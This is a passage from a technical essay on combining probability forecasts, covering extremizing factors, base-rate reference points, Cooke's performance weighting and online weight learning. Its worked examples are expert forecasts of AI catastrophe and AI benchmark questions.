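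For the two camps' medians, this rule gives the sceptics about 133 times the weight of the concerned participants and produces a pooled forecast of 0.27%. The reasoning is that a calibrated forecaster who gives a probability near zero probably knows more than one who gives 20%. If the sceptics are merely overconfident, the rule gives nearly all the weight to the wrong camp.

If the two forecasters instead have independent evidence and an unknown shared prior, Arieli and colleagues suggest using the mean of the forecasts as the prior, then multiplying and correcting the odds as usual. This rule's regret is 0.0260, and no rule can get below 0.0225. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the evidence, and finds a rule that almost reaches this limit. For forecasts at most 0.4 apart, Arieli and colleagues' formula is algebraically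 the same as the weighting by 1/(p(1−p)), so it also gives 0.27% for the two camps.

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, make the problem harder by assuming that even complete evidence might leave the event uncertain. In their version, the forecasters have independent evidence about which of two hidden conditions holds, and the organiser doesn't know how likely the event is under either condition. Their rule multiplies each forecast's log odds by 0.585 and adds the results.

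| Rule | Worst-case regret | Pool of 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0625 | 10.1% |
| Mean as prior, then multiply | 0.0311 | 0.27% |
| Log odds times 0.585, then add | 0.0255 | 0.86% |

No rule can have a worst-case regret below 0.0234 here, so Chen and colleagues' rule is close to the best available. But this is weak evidence about which forecast to give for AI catastrophe. Regret is a squared error, so if the correct forecast were 0.27%, reporting 1.7% would add only 0.0002 to the regret. The worst cases that determine these rankings involve much larger probabilities, which allow larger errors, so a rule that performs well in them may still be badly wrong about whether a risk is 2% or 0.2%.

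Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem either. Arieli and colleagues prove that as the number of forecasters with independent evidence grows, the regret of every rule that ignores the prior approaches 1/4, which is no better than always saying 50%. In a large crowd, for example, three quarters might say 75% and the rest 25%. If everyone's prior was 50%, the evidence favours the event. If it was 70%, most of them found only slight evidence for the event, while a quarter found strong evidence against it, and the combined evidence indicates it won't happen. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so asking people for their priors would be far more useful than recruiting more people.

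Averaging looks better in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), which studies forecasts of a quantity. The paper assumes, roughly, that each further piece of evidence adds less than the one before, which excludes cases like the two coin tosses. It compares rules by the share of the possible improvement on the prior that each one guarantees. With two forecasters, a random pick guarantees 50% and the mean guarantees about 71%, the most that any rule using only the forecasts can guarantee. With five, the mean guarantees 34%, and the limit for such rules is 36%. An organiser who knows the prior can raise the guarantees to 76% for two forecasters and 41% for five by moving the mean further from the prior.

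The two results differ partly because a general quantity, such as economic growth, has no equivalent of probabilities of 0% and 100%. A forecast of 3.5% growth isn't a sign of better information than a forecast of 1.5%. When you can't tell how much forecasters know from how extreme their forecasts are, it is hard to improve on the mean without knowing the prior.

### What calibrated forecasts can reveal together

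An organiser with a long enough series of forecasts can sometimes learn how the forecasters' evidence is related. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated rain forecasters.

| Part of the period | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | True frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
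| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from calibration alone. Forecaster 2 says 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Forecaster 1 says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days overall. The first third accounts for all of that rain, so it never rains in the middle third. Forecaster 1 says 2/3 only in the last third, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days.

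None of the usual rules gives the correct answers, which are 2/3 when the forecasters disagree and 0 when they agree. Both kinds of average give 1/2 and 1/3 in those two cases. Multiplying the odds and correcting for the overall frequency of rain, 4/9, gives 56% and 24%. The organiser can do better by knowing how often each pair of forecasts occurs, without seeing any weather.

Calibration usually leaves a range of possible answers. Guo and colleagues choose the action with the best guaranteed result over that range. If the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, that guaranteed result is at least as good as the one from following the best single forecaster, although someone who knew the prior and how the evidence arose could do better.

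The method could suit questions about AI that recur often, such as monthly benchmark results, if the forecasters have been shown to be calibrated. It can't help with a single question about existential catastrophe, because there is no series of forecasts and no way to check calibration.

### Sorting disagreements about AI

To apply these results to a panel on AI, an organiser has to find out why its members disagree. A useful test is whether they would still disagree after sharing everything they know.

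If they would, they probably hold different worldviews. For example, one forecaster may expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, while another expects it to spread slowly, as most earlier technologies did. Combining their forecasts resembles weighing alternative cases, so the natural rule is the arithmetic mean, weighted by the chance that each worldview is right. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration fit this description best, because eight weeks of shared arguments hardly moved them.

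However, an official who weights the forecasts equally overrides the forecasters' judgements of each other's views. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to a worldview in which the risk is 20%, because 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. An official who gives that worldview a 50% chance is rejecting the sceptics' judgement of it and needs a reason to do so.

If sharing information would bring the forecasts together, the forecasters have different private evidence. Suppose an AI company's employee has tested an unreleased model and gives an 80% chance that some model will pass a benchmark this year, while an outside engineer who has studied the benchmark gives 30%. If their evidence is independent and both started at 50%, the pooled forecast should be 63%. If both started at 30% instead, the engineer's evidence has not changed the odds, and the pooled forecast should be 80%.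 Where confidentiality allows, having them exchange evidence and forecast again is better, because it also shows how much of the evidence they already had in common.

Some disagreements disappear once everyone answers the same question. One person may give a 30% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, meaning a system that can do every job, while another gives 80%, meaning a system that can do most office work. The best response is to define the term and ask again. If the question's wording can't be changed and a judge will later choose between the two definitions, the organiser should average the forecasts, weighting each by the chance that the judge chooses its definition. That gives 55% if the judge is equally likely to choose either one. But if the organiser wants the chance that at least one definition is met, the answer is 80%, because any system that can do every job can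 also do most office work.

Members of real panels usually disagree for all of these reasons. People with the same worldview may have seen different evidence, and people with different worldviews often define terms differently. Applying one formula to all the forecasts at once treats every disagreement as if it had the same cause. An organiser can instead settle the definitions first, then combine the evidence within each worldview, and finally average across worldviews.

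## Extremizing the pooled forecast

When forecasters hold partly separate evidence, averaging their log odds gives too timid an answer and multiplying their odds gives too bold a one. Extremizing is the usual compromise. It multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor d above 1:

extremized log odds = d × (w₁ × log odds of p₁ + … + wₙ × log odds of pₙ).

If the pooled probability is p, the extremized one is p^d / (p^d + (1−p)^d). With d = 2, a pooled probability of 60% (odds of 1.5) becomes 69% (odds of 2.25), 80% becomes 94%, 10% becomes 1.2%, and 50% stays the same.

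With n equally weighted forecasters, d = 1 gives geometric pooling and d = n multiplies the odds together. Choosing d therefore means judging how much of the panel's evidence is separate. Chen and colleagues, for example, apply a multiple of 0.585 to each of two forecasts, which is equivalent to d = 1.17.

An extremized geometric pool no longer preserves unanimity. With d = 2, for example, a panel that agrees on 60% gets a pooled forecast of 69%. The pool is also no longer externally Bayesian, because it counts evidence that all the forecasters share d times.

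Extremizing also increases the penalty when a forecast is wrong. Moving a forecast from 80% to 94% improves the expected log score only if such events happen more than 88% of the time, and the expected Brier score only if they happen more than 87% of the time. An organiser who makes this adjustment is assuming that the pool is underconfident by at least 7 or 8 percentage points, depending on the score.

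### Why pooled forecasts end up too close to the middle

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron, Mellers and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. One is that the probability scale is bounded. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and one forecaster sets the odds four times too high while another sets them four times too low. They report 98.7% and 82.6%. Averaging their log odds gives 95%, but averaging their probabilities gives only 90.7%, because there is more room for error below 95% than above it.

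The other cause is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, so each sensibly stays nearer the middle, as both forecasters did in the example of the 1,000 AI systems.

Averaging log odds cancels opposite errors of this kind, so an organiser who already pools this way can't justify extremizing by the shape of the probability scale. The organiser needs evidence that the forecasters know different things or that they habitually hedge.

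*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) examines how different methods improve forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by cancelling random noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and extracted more of the information spread across forecasters. Extremizing is a crude attempt to recover that information by adjusting the pooled forecast with a single number.

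### How overlapping evidence determines the factor

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar worked out how large the extremizing factor should be in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. In their model, the evidence about a question consists of many small pieces, some favouring the event and some counting against it. The event happens if all the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum, so forecasts differ only because people see different pieces.

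Suppose N forecasters each see a share δ of the pile, and any two of them have a proportion λ of their evidence in common. The best factor is then

d = γ√(1−δ) / √(1−γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N−1)λ).

The quantity γ is roughly the number of independent forecasters that the panel is worth. Ten people who share half their evidence are worth fewer than two. (The model applies d to normal scores, the points on a bell curve that correspond to each probability. These behave much like log odds.)

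The next table applies the formula to ten forecasters who each see 5% of the evidence and all say 60%.

| Evidence any two forecasters share | Best factor | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 99.98% |
| 25% | 3.3 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 68% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 63% |
| All | 1 | 60% |

Most of the effect disappears once a quarter of the forecasters' information overlaps. An extremizing factor above 3 is therefore hard to justify for forecasters who read the same news, even if each also has some private information.

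These factors are the best given only the forecasts. Someone who could see all the underlying evidence would want a different factor on each question, sometimes below 1 and occasionally negative. Satopää and his co-authors prove that this ideal factor for the average normal score is more likely than not to exceed 1 unless all the forecasters have the same information. Moving the pooled forecast slightly away from 50% is therefore likely to help across many questions, but it can easily make the forecast on a single question worse.

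Under the model, the extremizing factor should rise with the number and diversity of forecasters, and fall when they collaborate or use the same sources. Teams of superforecasters need little or no extremizing because each member already knows most of what the others know. Forecasters who rated their own expertise higher also needed less extremizing in data from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

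### Evidence from geopolitical tournaments

The best-known test is *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), in which more than 1,300 forecasters gave probabilities for 69 geopolitical events. In the model, each person's log odds equal the log odds justified by the evidence, shrunk toward zero, plus random error. Averaging the log odds removes the error, and multiplying the average by d undoes the shrinkage.

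The extremized geometric pool had the best Brier score. The plain geometric pool beat both the mean and the median but did worse than some more elaborate methods.

The data put the best factor between 1.16 and 3.92, a range that would turn a pooled forecast of 70% into anything from 73% to 97%. With only 69 questions, a factor chosen after the outcomes are known may fit chance patterns in that set and may not suit the next one.

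A smaller test used the partial-information model, which needs no past outcomes because it estimates δ and λ from the forecasts themselves. It assumes that well-informed forecasts lie far from 50% and that forecasts based on the same information lie close together. Satopää and colleagues applied it to 44 superforecasters and 123 events, of which 23 happened. The mean scored 0.132, the geometric pool 0.128 and the model 0.123. Forecasting the overall frequency of 19% for every event would have scored 0.152. The ranking is the same as in the larger test, but the differences are small for a sample of 123 events.

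### A factor for organisers who can't measure the overlap

When there is no record from which to estimate d, an organiser can look for a factor that does tolerably well however much evidence the forecasters share. Neyman and Roughgarden derived one for forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, under the same assumption as in their result on averaging. Their rule moves the mean away from a known prior:

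pooled forecast = prior + d × (mean of the forecasts − prior).

Two extreme cases show why the factor can't be very large. Suppose k forecasters either all see the same signal or all see independent ones, and the quantity is the sum of the signals. If the signals are identical, the mean is already right and d should be 1. If they are independent, each forecaster sees only one part of the sum, so d should be k. A fixed d loses a share (d−1)² of the possible improvement in the first case and (1−d/k)² in the second. Setting the two losses equal gives

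d = 2k / (k+1),

which is 1.33 for two forecasters and never reaches 2, however many there are.

Their full result covers a wider range of situations and gives a slightly smaller factor:

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of forecasters grows. Suppose growth has averaged 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their mean is 1.3%, and applying the factor for three forecasters, 1.41, moves the pooled forecast further from the 3% average, to 0.6%.

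Neyman and Roughgarden note that their factor fits the empirical findings of *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), which chose its factor for normally distributed evidence. But their guarantee covers squared errors in averages of quantities, measured from a prior that the organiser knows. People who apply 1.73 to log odds are relying on an analogy. The number may still be a sensible default, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

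### How the pools performed on Metaculus

The analogy works reasonably well in practice. The next table compares the pools on 899 yes/no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by autumn 2021. All the pools give recent forecasts more weight. A log score nearer zero is better.

| Pool | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, measured from 36% | 0.106 | −0.340 |
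| Geometric, factor of 1.55, measured from 50% | 0.111 | −0.350 |
| Geometric, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, measured from 50% | 0.111 | −0.351 |
| Mean, factor of 1.60, measured from 50% | 0.112 | −0.355 |
| Geometric, no extremizing | 0.116 | −0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | −0.381 |
| Mean, no extremizing | 0.122 | −0.392 |

Neyman and Roughgarden's factor did as well as 1.55, even though 1.55 was chosen in hindsight as the value that best fitted these questions. The top row also benefits from some hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance that about 36% of the questions would resolve yes, although that share had been fairly stable.

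The geometric pool seems to beat the mean partly because it is more extreme to begin with. Their log scores differ by 0.022 without extremizing, but by only 0.005 once each pool is extremized by its own best factor. So these results are weaker evidence for averaging log odds than they first appear, at least on questions where few forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than either choice. Without it, the plain geometric pool's Brier score worsened from 0.116 to 0.130, a change almost three times as large as the improvement from extremizing.

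Too large an extremizing factor harms the forecast. On 847 of the resolved questions, a factor of 2.5 improved the geometric pool's Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its log score from −0.370 to −0.386. A few confident mistakes can worsen the log score this much.

The gain also appeared to be shrinking. By Metaculus's own measure, the community's forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident from then until the analysis in 2021. Repeatedly choosing the best factor for the last 100 questions and applying it to the next ones would have produced almost no gain on the latest 200 or so. The mean factor over a platform's whole history can therefore be a poor choice for future questions.

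Metaculus forecasters can usually see the community's prediction before they enter their own, so they share a large piece of evidence. The partial-information model therefore implies a small extremizing factor for such a crowd.

### Where to extremize from

The basic formula pushes every forecast away from 50%, which is often the wrong reference point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

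An organiser who knows the base rate can measure from it instead. If b is the log odds of the base rate and m the pooled log odds, the rule becomes

extremized log odds = b + d × (m − b).

If the pooled forecast for Phoenix is 30% and the factor d is 1.5, extremizing from 50% lowers the forecast to 22%, while extremizing from the base rate of 10% raises it to 46%. When d equals the number of forecasters, extremizing from the base rate is the same as using the multiplicative formula that divides by the shared prior. Extremizing from the base rate also responds correctly to shared news, provided the organiser updates the base rate along with the forecasts.

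The reference point is less obvious when a question has several outcomes. The usual method raises each pooled probability to the power d and rescales the results so they sum to 1, which moves the forecasts away from an equal split. With d = 1.73, a pooled forecast of 40% on a yes/no question falls to 33%. But if 40% is the forecast for one of ten outcomes and the other nine split the rest equally, it rises to 71%.

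Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, lets past results choose the reference point. It fits two numbers, a and d, to a record of forecasts and outcomes:

recalibrated log odds = a + d × m.

This is the base-rate formula with a = (1−d) × b. If the past forecasts were overconfident, the fitted d is below 1 and the correction moves forecasts towards the middle. Developers use the same formula to recalibrate AI forecasters. Fitting a and d requires enough resolved questions, and future questions have to resemble those.

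Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a different curve, the beta-transformed linear pool. It passes the weighted mean through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Setting the curve's two parameters to the same value above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and unequal values move that reference point.

Lichtendahl and colleagues found the beta curve almost indistinguishable from the ordinary formula. The beta curve with both parameters at 5 and the ordinary formula with a factor of 2.5 both turn a mean of 60% into 73%. But the small gap between them matters for rare events. The mean forecast of the two camps in the adversarial collaboration was 10.1%, which the beta curve turns into 0.09% and the ordinary formula into 0.42%. Data from everyday questions could hardly show which curve is better for probabilities that low.

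Powell and colleagues' skew-adjusted extremizing also uses the skew of the forecasts. If most forecasts are near 30% and a few are near 90%, the minority may know something that the majority doesn't, so the rule shifts the pool towards them. On AI risk, the direction of the skew depends on whether forecasts are expressed as probabilities or log odds. The 22 forecasts in the collaboration have a long upper tail as probabilities, with a mean of 11.9% and a median of 2.2%. They have a long lower tail as log odds, since their geometric pool of 1.2% is below the median. A rule that favors a seemingly well-informed minority could therefore shift the pool towards the people at 55% or the people at 0.0001%.

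### When the pool should move towards the middle

Extremizing can also move the pooled forecast in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl and colleagues show this with a model in which experts see samples of loans and forecast whether another loan will default. Every expert starts with a flat prior over the default rate, so an expert who has seen s defaults among n loans reports a probability of (1+s)/(2+n).

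Suppose two experts share a prior of 50% and each sees two loans. Both of the first expert's loans default, so she forecasts 75%. One of the second expert's loans defaults, so he forecasts 50%. The mean of their forecasts is 62.5%. If the experts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the right forecast is 4/6, or 67%. Extremizing helps here because it moves the mean away from the prior, toward 67%.

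But if one loan was common to both samples, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. The second expert's other loan therefore didn't default. Together they have seen only three loans, two of which defaulted. The right forecast is 3/5, or 60%, so the organiser should move the mean towards 50%.

If both had reported 75% with one loan in common, they would have seen three defaults out of three, and the right forecast would be 80%. So shared evidence doesn't always reverse the correction. In the models that Lichtendahl and colleagues study, it shrinks the correction and means that the pooled forecast should move towards the base rate in more cases. When the evidence is normally distributed and the base rate isn't one half, moving towards the base rate can be correct even if the experts share no evidence.

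They also tested fitted versions of their pools on about a million American home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and some 73,000 used cars, of which about 12% were defective. Three machine-learning models supplied the forecasts for each dataset. The new pools were more accurate than the existing methods, most of which ignore the base rate or set it at one half. Someone pooling forecasts of an unprecedented event has to assume how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, because there are no past cases like these from which to estimate it.

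### Extremizing forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe was 0.12%, and the concerned camp's was 20%. The geometric pool of the two medians was 1.7%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 lowers this to about 0.09%, so including the concerned camp's much higher forecast gives a lower risk than using the sceptics' median alone.

The result looks absurd because the formula measures forecasts from 50%, so a forecast of 20% counts as evidence against a catastrophe. The formula assumes that both camps started at even odds, that each found separate reasons to lower its estimate, and that these reasons should be added together. The concerned participants would be unlikely to describe their view that way.

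Other reference points give very different answers with the same factor.

| Reference point | Pool of 1.7% after extremizing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 12% |

No record of comparable events can settle which row is right, because deciding which events are comparable already means taking a side in much of the argument about AI risk. The base rate is zero if we count technologies that have ended civilisation, but high if we count cases of one species displacing another.

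An organiser could instead extremize away from the pooled forecast from an earlier round of the same question. At the start of the collaboration, the two medians were 25% and 0.10%, which pool to 1.8%. Extremizing the final 1.7% away from 1.8% gives 1.6%. This baseline is easier to defend because the change between rounds at least reflects something the participants learned or reconsidered. But the correction then covers only eight weeks of change and does not adjust for the evidence participants already had at the start.

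The assumption of separate evidence is just as doubtful. The participants had eight weeks to share any private evidence they began with, so if an organiser set the overlap in their evidence based on what is known about the project, the partial-information model would give an extremizing factor close to 1.

Estimating the overlap from the forecasts would be a mistake here. The camps had seen much the same evidence and drawn opposite conclusions from it, but the model assumes that forecasts differ only because the evidence behind them differs. Given the gap between 20% and 0.12%, the estimated overlap would be too low.

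Past tournaments can't supply the missing factor either. A factor fitted to geopolitical questions measures how underconfident those crowds were about events a few months away, and the Metaculus record shows that even one crowd's underconfidence can mostly disappear within a few years. Forecasters as a group have also recently underestimated AI progress, and extremizing can push a forecast that is already too low even lower.

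For long-run AI risk, then, the sensible factor is 1. Extremizing is easier to justify for short-run AI questions that recur often, such as whether a model will pass a given benchmark by the end of the quarter, if the forecasters work separately and have different sources. The organiser could fit a and d on earlier quarters, check them on later ones, and drop the correction if it stops improving the forecasts.

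## Weighting forecasters by past performance

A pooling rule usually doesn't specify how much weight each forecaster gets, and the weights can matter as much as the rule, as they did in the geometric pool of the two camps' medians. Performance weighting gives more weight to forecasters who have been more accurate on questions with known answers. It helps only if accuracy on those questions carries over to the question being forecast, and if there are enough of those questions to tell skill from luck.

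### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Experts estimate quantities, such as a number of years, by giving three figures for each: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one that the true value has a 5% chance of exceeding.

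Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer ten or more seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. An expert's three figures divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares over N seed questions, the mismatch is

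T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where an empty range adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. (The analyst reads it off a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is an approximation for small N.) It is close to 0 for an expert whose intervals keep missing the truth.

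The information score rewards narrow intervals. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest span that contains every expert's figures and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If the expert's four ranges take up shares r₁ to r₄ of that span, the score for the question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

and the analyst averages this over the questions. If the 90% interval sits in the middle of the span with the median halfway along it, the score is 0.37 when the interval fills half the span, 0.95 when it fills a quarter and 1.76 when it fills a tenth.

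Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The next table covers three experts who have answered ten seed questions and whose average information scores are those given above.

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.251 | 72% | 72% |
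| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.096 | 27% | 28% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest intervals, but six of the ten true values fall outside them. Calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores differ much less, so experts can't gain weight by giving narrow intervals that miss the true values.

The last column uses a cut-off, a calibration score below which an expert gets no weight. To choose it, the analyst tries every option: keeping all three experts, dropping C, and dropping both B and C. The analyst scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product.

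The result is a linear pool with unequal weights. Suppose A, B and C give chances of 10%, 30% and 90% that AI will pass some threshold by 2030. Equal weights give 43%, and the weights in the last column give 16%.

### How well it has worked

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 panels of 4 to 21 experts each. In 32 of them, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information. But this test favors performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes earlier comparisons of this kind for judging the weights by the same formula that had produced them, and on the same seed questions.

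To answer the second objection, Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from about 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 panels. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in five million.

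Performance weights have the advantage because they produce narrower distributions. On the questions held back for testing, they were less well calibrated than equal weights, with an average calibration score of 0.43 rather than 0.54 across the 49 panels, but the gain in information more than made up for this. In the original 33 panels, performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to halving the length of a 90% interval. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might still prefer equal weights.

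Holding questions back doesn't answer the first objection, because the test still uses Cooke's own score. There is some evidence from other measures. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older panels in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. These predictions came from only 62 panels, so they are far from independent.

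Earlier tests had been less favourable. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem in 2008, left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be due to chance. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it.

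In his example, two experts forecast coin tosses, one always giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, likelihood-based weights are equal, so the pool gives tails a 50% chance. Leaving one tail out when calculating the weights gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the pool gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. Forecasting each of ten tosses this way, with weights based on the other nine, reduces the pool's likelihood to about a hundredth of its value with equal weights.

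The reply is largely right. A new toss would be equally likely to land either way, so the pool would assign the actual result a probability of 68% half the time and 32% the other half. This lowers the likelihood by about 7% per toss on average, compared with 36% in the leave-one-out test. Learning weights from a few tosses still does worse than using equal weights when equal weights were right all along.

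In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied the model to thirteen forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that performance weights can improve a pooled judgement, but with "no a-priori guarantee of improvement".

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Some critics doubt that anyone can build a valid measure of expertise for setting weights. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies that these critics did not use the extensive public data on experts' past performance.

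Those data show lasting differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

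Measuring the differences with so few questions is the harder problem. If one of expert B's four misses in the example above had fallen inside the interval, B's calibration score would have tripled to 0.31, their weight would have risen from 28% to 54%, and the pooled forecast would have risen from 16% to 21%. Weights can be even less stable in real panels. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for a 2018 panel of 20 ice-sheet experts 560 times, leaving out each possible set of three of the 16 seed questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 1.

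A simple case shows how much data an organiser needs. Two unbiased forecasters predict a quantity, with independent errors that have variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights, 0.6 and 0.4, give the pool an error variance of 0.6, while equal weights give 0.625. Missing the best weight by e adds 2.5e² to the variance, so a mistake of 0.1 cancels the gain over equal weights. If the errors are normally distributed and the organiser estimates their variances from n past questions, the typical mistake is about 0.48/√n. Estimated weights therefore need about 23 questions to do as well as equal ones, more than most of Cooke's panels had.

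Far less data is needed when forecasters differ greatly in skill. If the variances were 1 and 4, a handful of questions would be enough. This fits the results from the 49 panels, where performance weights improved the combined score by a factor of 2.1 when the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, but only 1.2 otherwise.

Correlated forecasters cause a different problem, which more data on each forecaster's accuracy can't solve. Suppose two forecasters always make the same error, with a variance of 1, and a third makes independent errors with a variance of 1.5. Weighting them by their true accuracy gives the first two 37.5% each and the third 25%, for a pooled variance of 0.656. Equal weights give a lower variance, 0.611. Accuracy weights do worse because they put more combined weight on the first two forecasters, even though the second adds no information to the first.

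Searching for the best cut-off seems to make the estimation problem worse. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and scored the pools on new questions with a proper scoring rule. Weights without a cut-off reduced the average penalty by 13–19% compared with equal weights. With an optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts and most of the gain disappeared. The simulated experts differed in skill by design, so the results can't show how often real panels have such differences. Still, they suggest that an organiser who uses performance weights should leave out the cut-off and perhaps move only part of the way from equal weights towards performance weights.

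### Measuring what each forecaster adds

In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2015) proposed contribution weights, which are based on how much each member improves the group's score. For example, suppose three people forecast 60%, 60% and 90% for an event that then happens. Their mean of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). Without the third person, the score would have been 0.16, so that person contributed 0.07. Without either of the others, it would have been 0.0625, so each of them contributed −0.0275. The organiser averages each person's contributions over many past questions, drops everyone whose average is negative, and weights the rest in proportion to their averages.

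Contribution weighting accounts for overlap, because a forecaster who repeats what others already know contributes little, but in a small group it can penalize overlap too heavily. In the last example about correlated forecasters, removing either of the two identical forecasters raises the error variance from 0.611 to only 0.625, while removing the third raises it to 1. Contribution weights would therefore give the third forecaster 93% of the weight and produce a pooled variance of 1.31, more than twice that of equal weights. In a small panel, the method is safer for deciding whom to leave out than for setting exact weights.

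A simpler approach is to choose a small group of top performers and weight them equally. Colson and Cooke describe the selection of superforecasters this way, since it effectively gave zero weight to 98% of the participants. The organiser only has to judge who belongs in the group, which takes less data than ranking its members. According to Hemming and colleagues, the benefit of adding people diminishes beyond about 5 to 12, so the group can be small. But the best past scores are partly due to luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a group chosen for being 10 points better than average should be only about 5 points better next time.

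### Learning weights as questions resolve

On a platform where questions resolve every week, the organiser can keep adjusting the weights. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) describes an algorithm that does this for geometric pooling. It starts with equal weights and fixes the weights for each question before seeing the forecasts. After the question resolves, it shifts the weights in the direction that would have improved the log score.

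The method's regret is how far its total log score falls short of that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the expected regret over T questions grows no faster than √T × ln T. The average regret per question therefore approaches zero, but slowly. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces the bound on this average only to a fifth. The bound also grows faster than the number of forecasters, so it is a weak guarantee for a large panel with a few dozen resolved questions.

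The guarantee assumes that every forecaster is calibrated. Without calibration, a single question can cause a loss that the pool never recovers. Suppose that on the first of 100 questions, an expert with half the weight gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ to something that then happens, while the other expert gives it 50%. The geometric pool gets a log score of about −50, and the second expert gets −0.69. If the second expert is then certain and correct on all the remaining questions, no later change to the weights can make up the difference. Calibrated experts would almost never make the first expert's error, because events to which they give tiny probabilities hardly ever happen.

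Neyman and Roughgarden show that approximate calibration is enough, as long as no expert understates a probability by more than some constant factor. That condition is in dispute for AI catastrophe, where the two camps disagree about whether the sceptics understate the risk a hundredfold. Learned weights are much better suited to recurring short-run questions, and to AI models that can answer thousands of them.

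### Weights that need no outcomes

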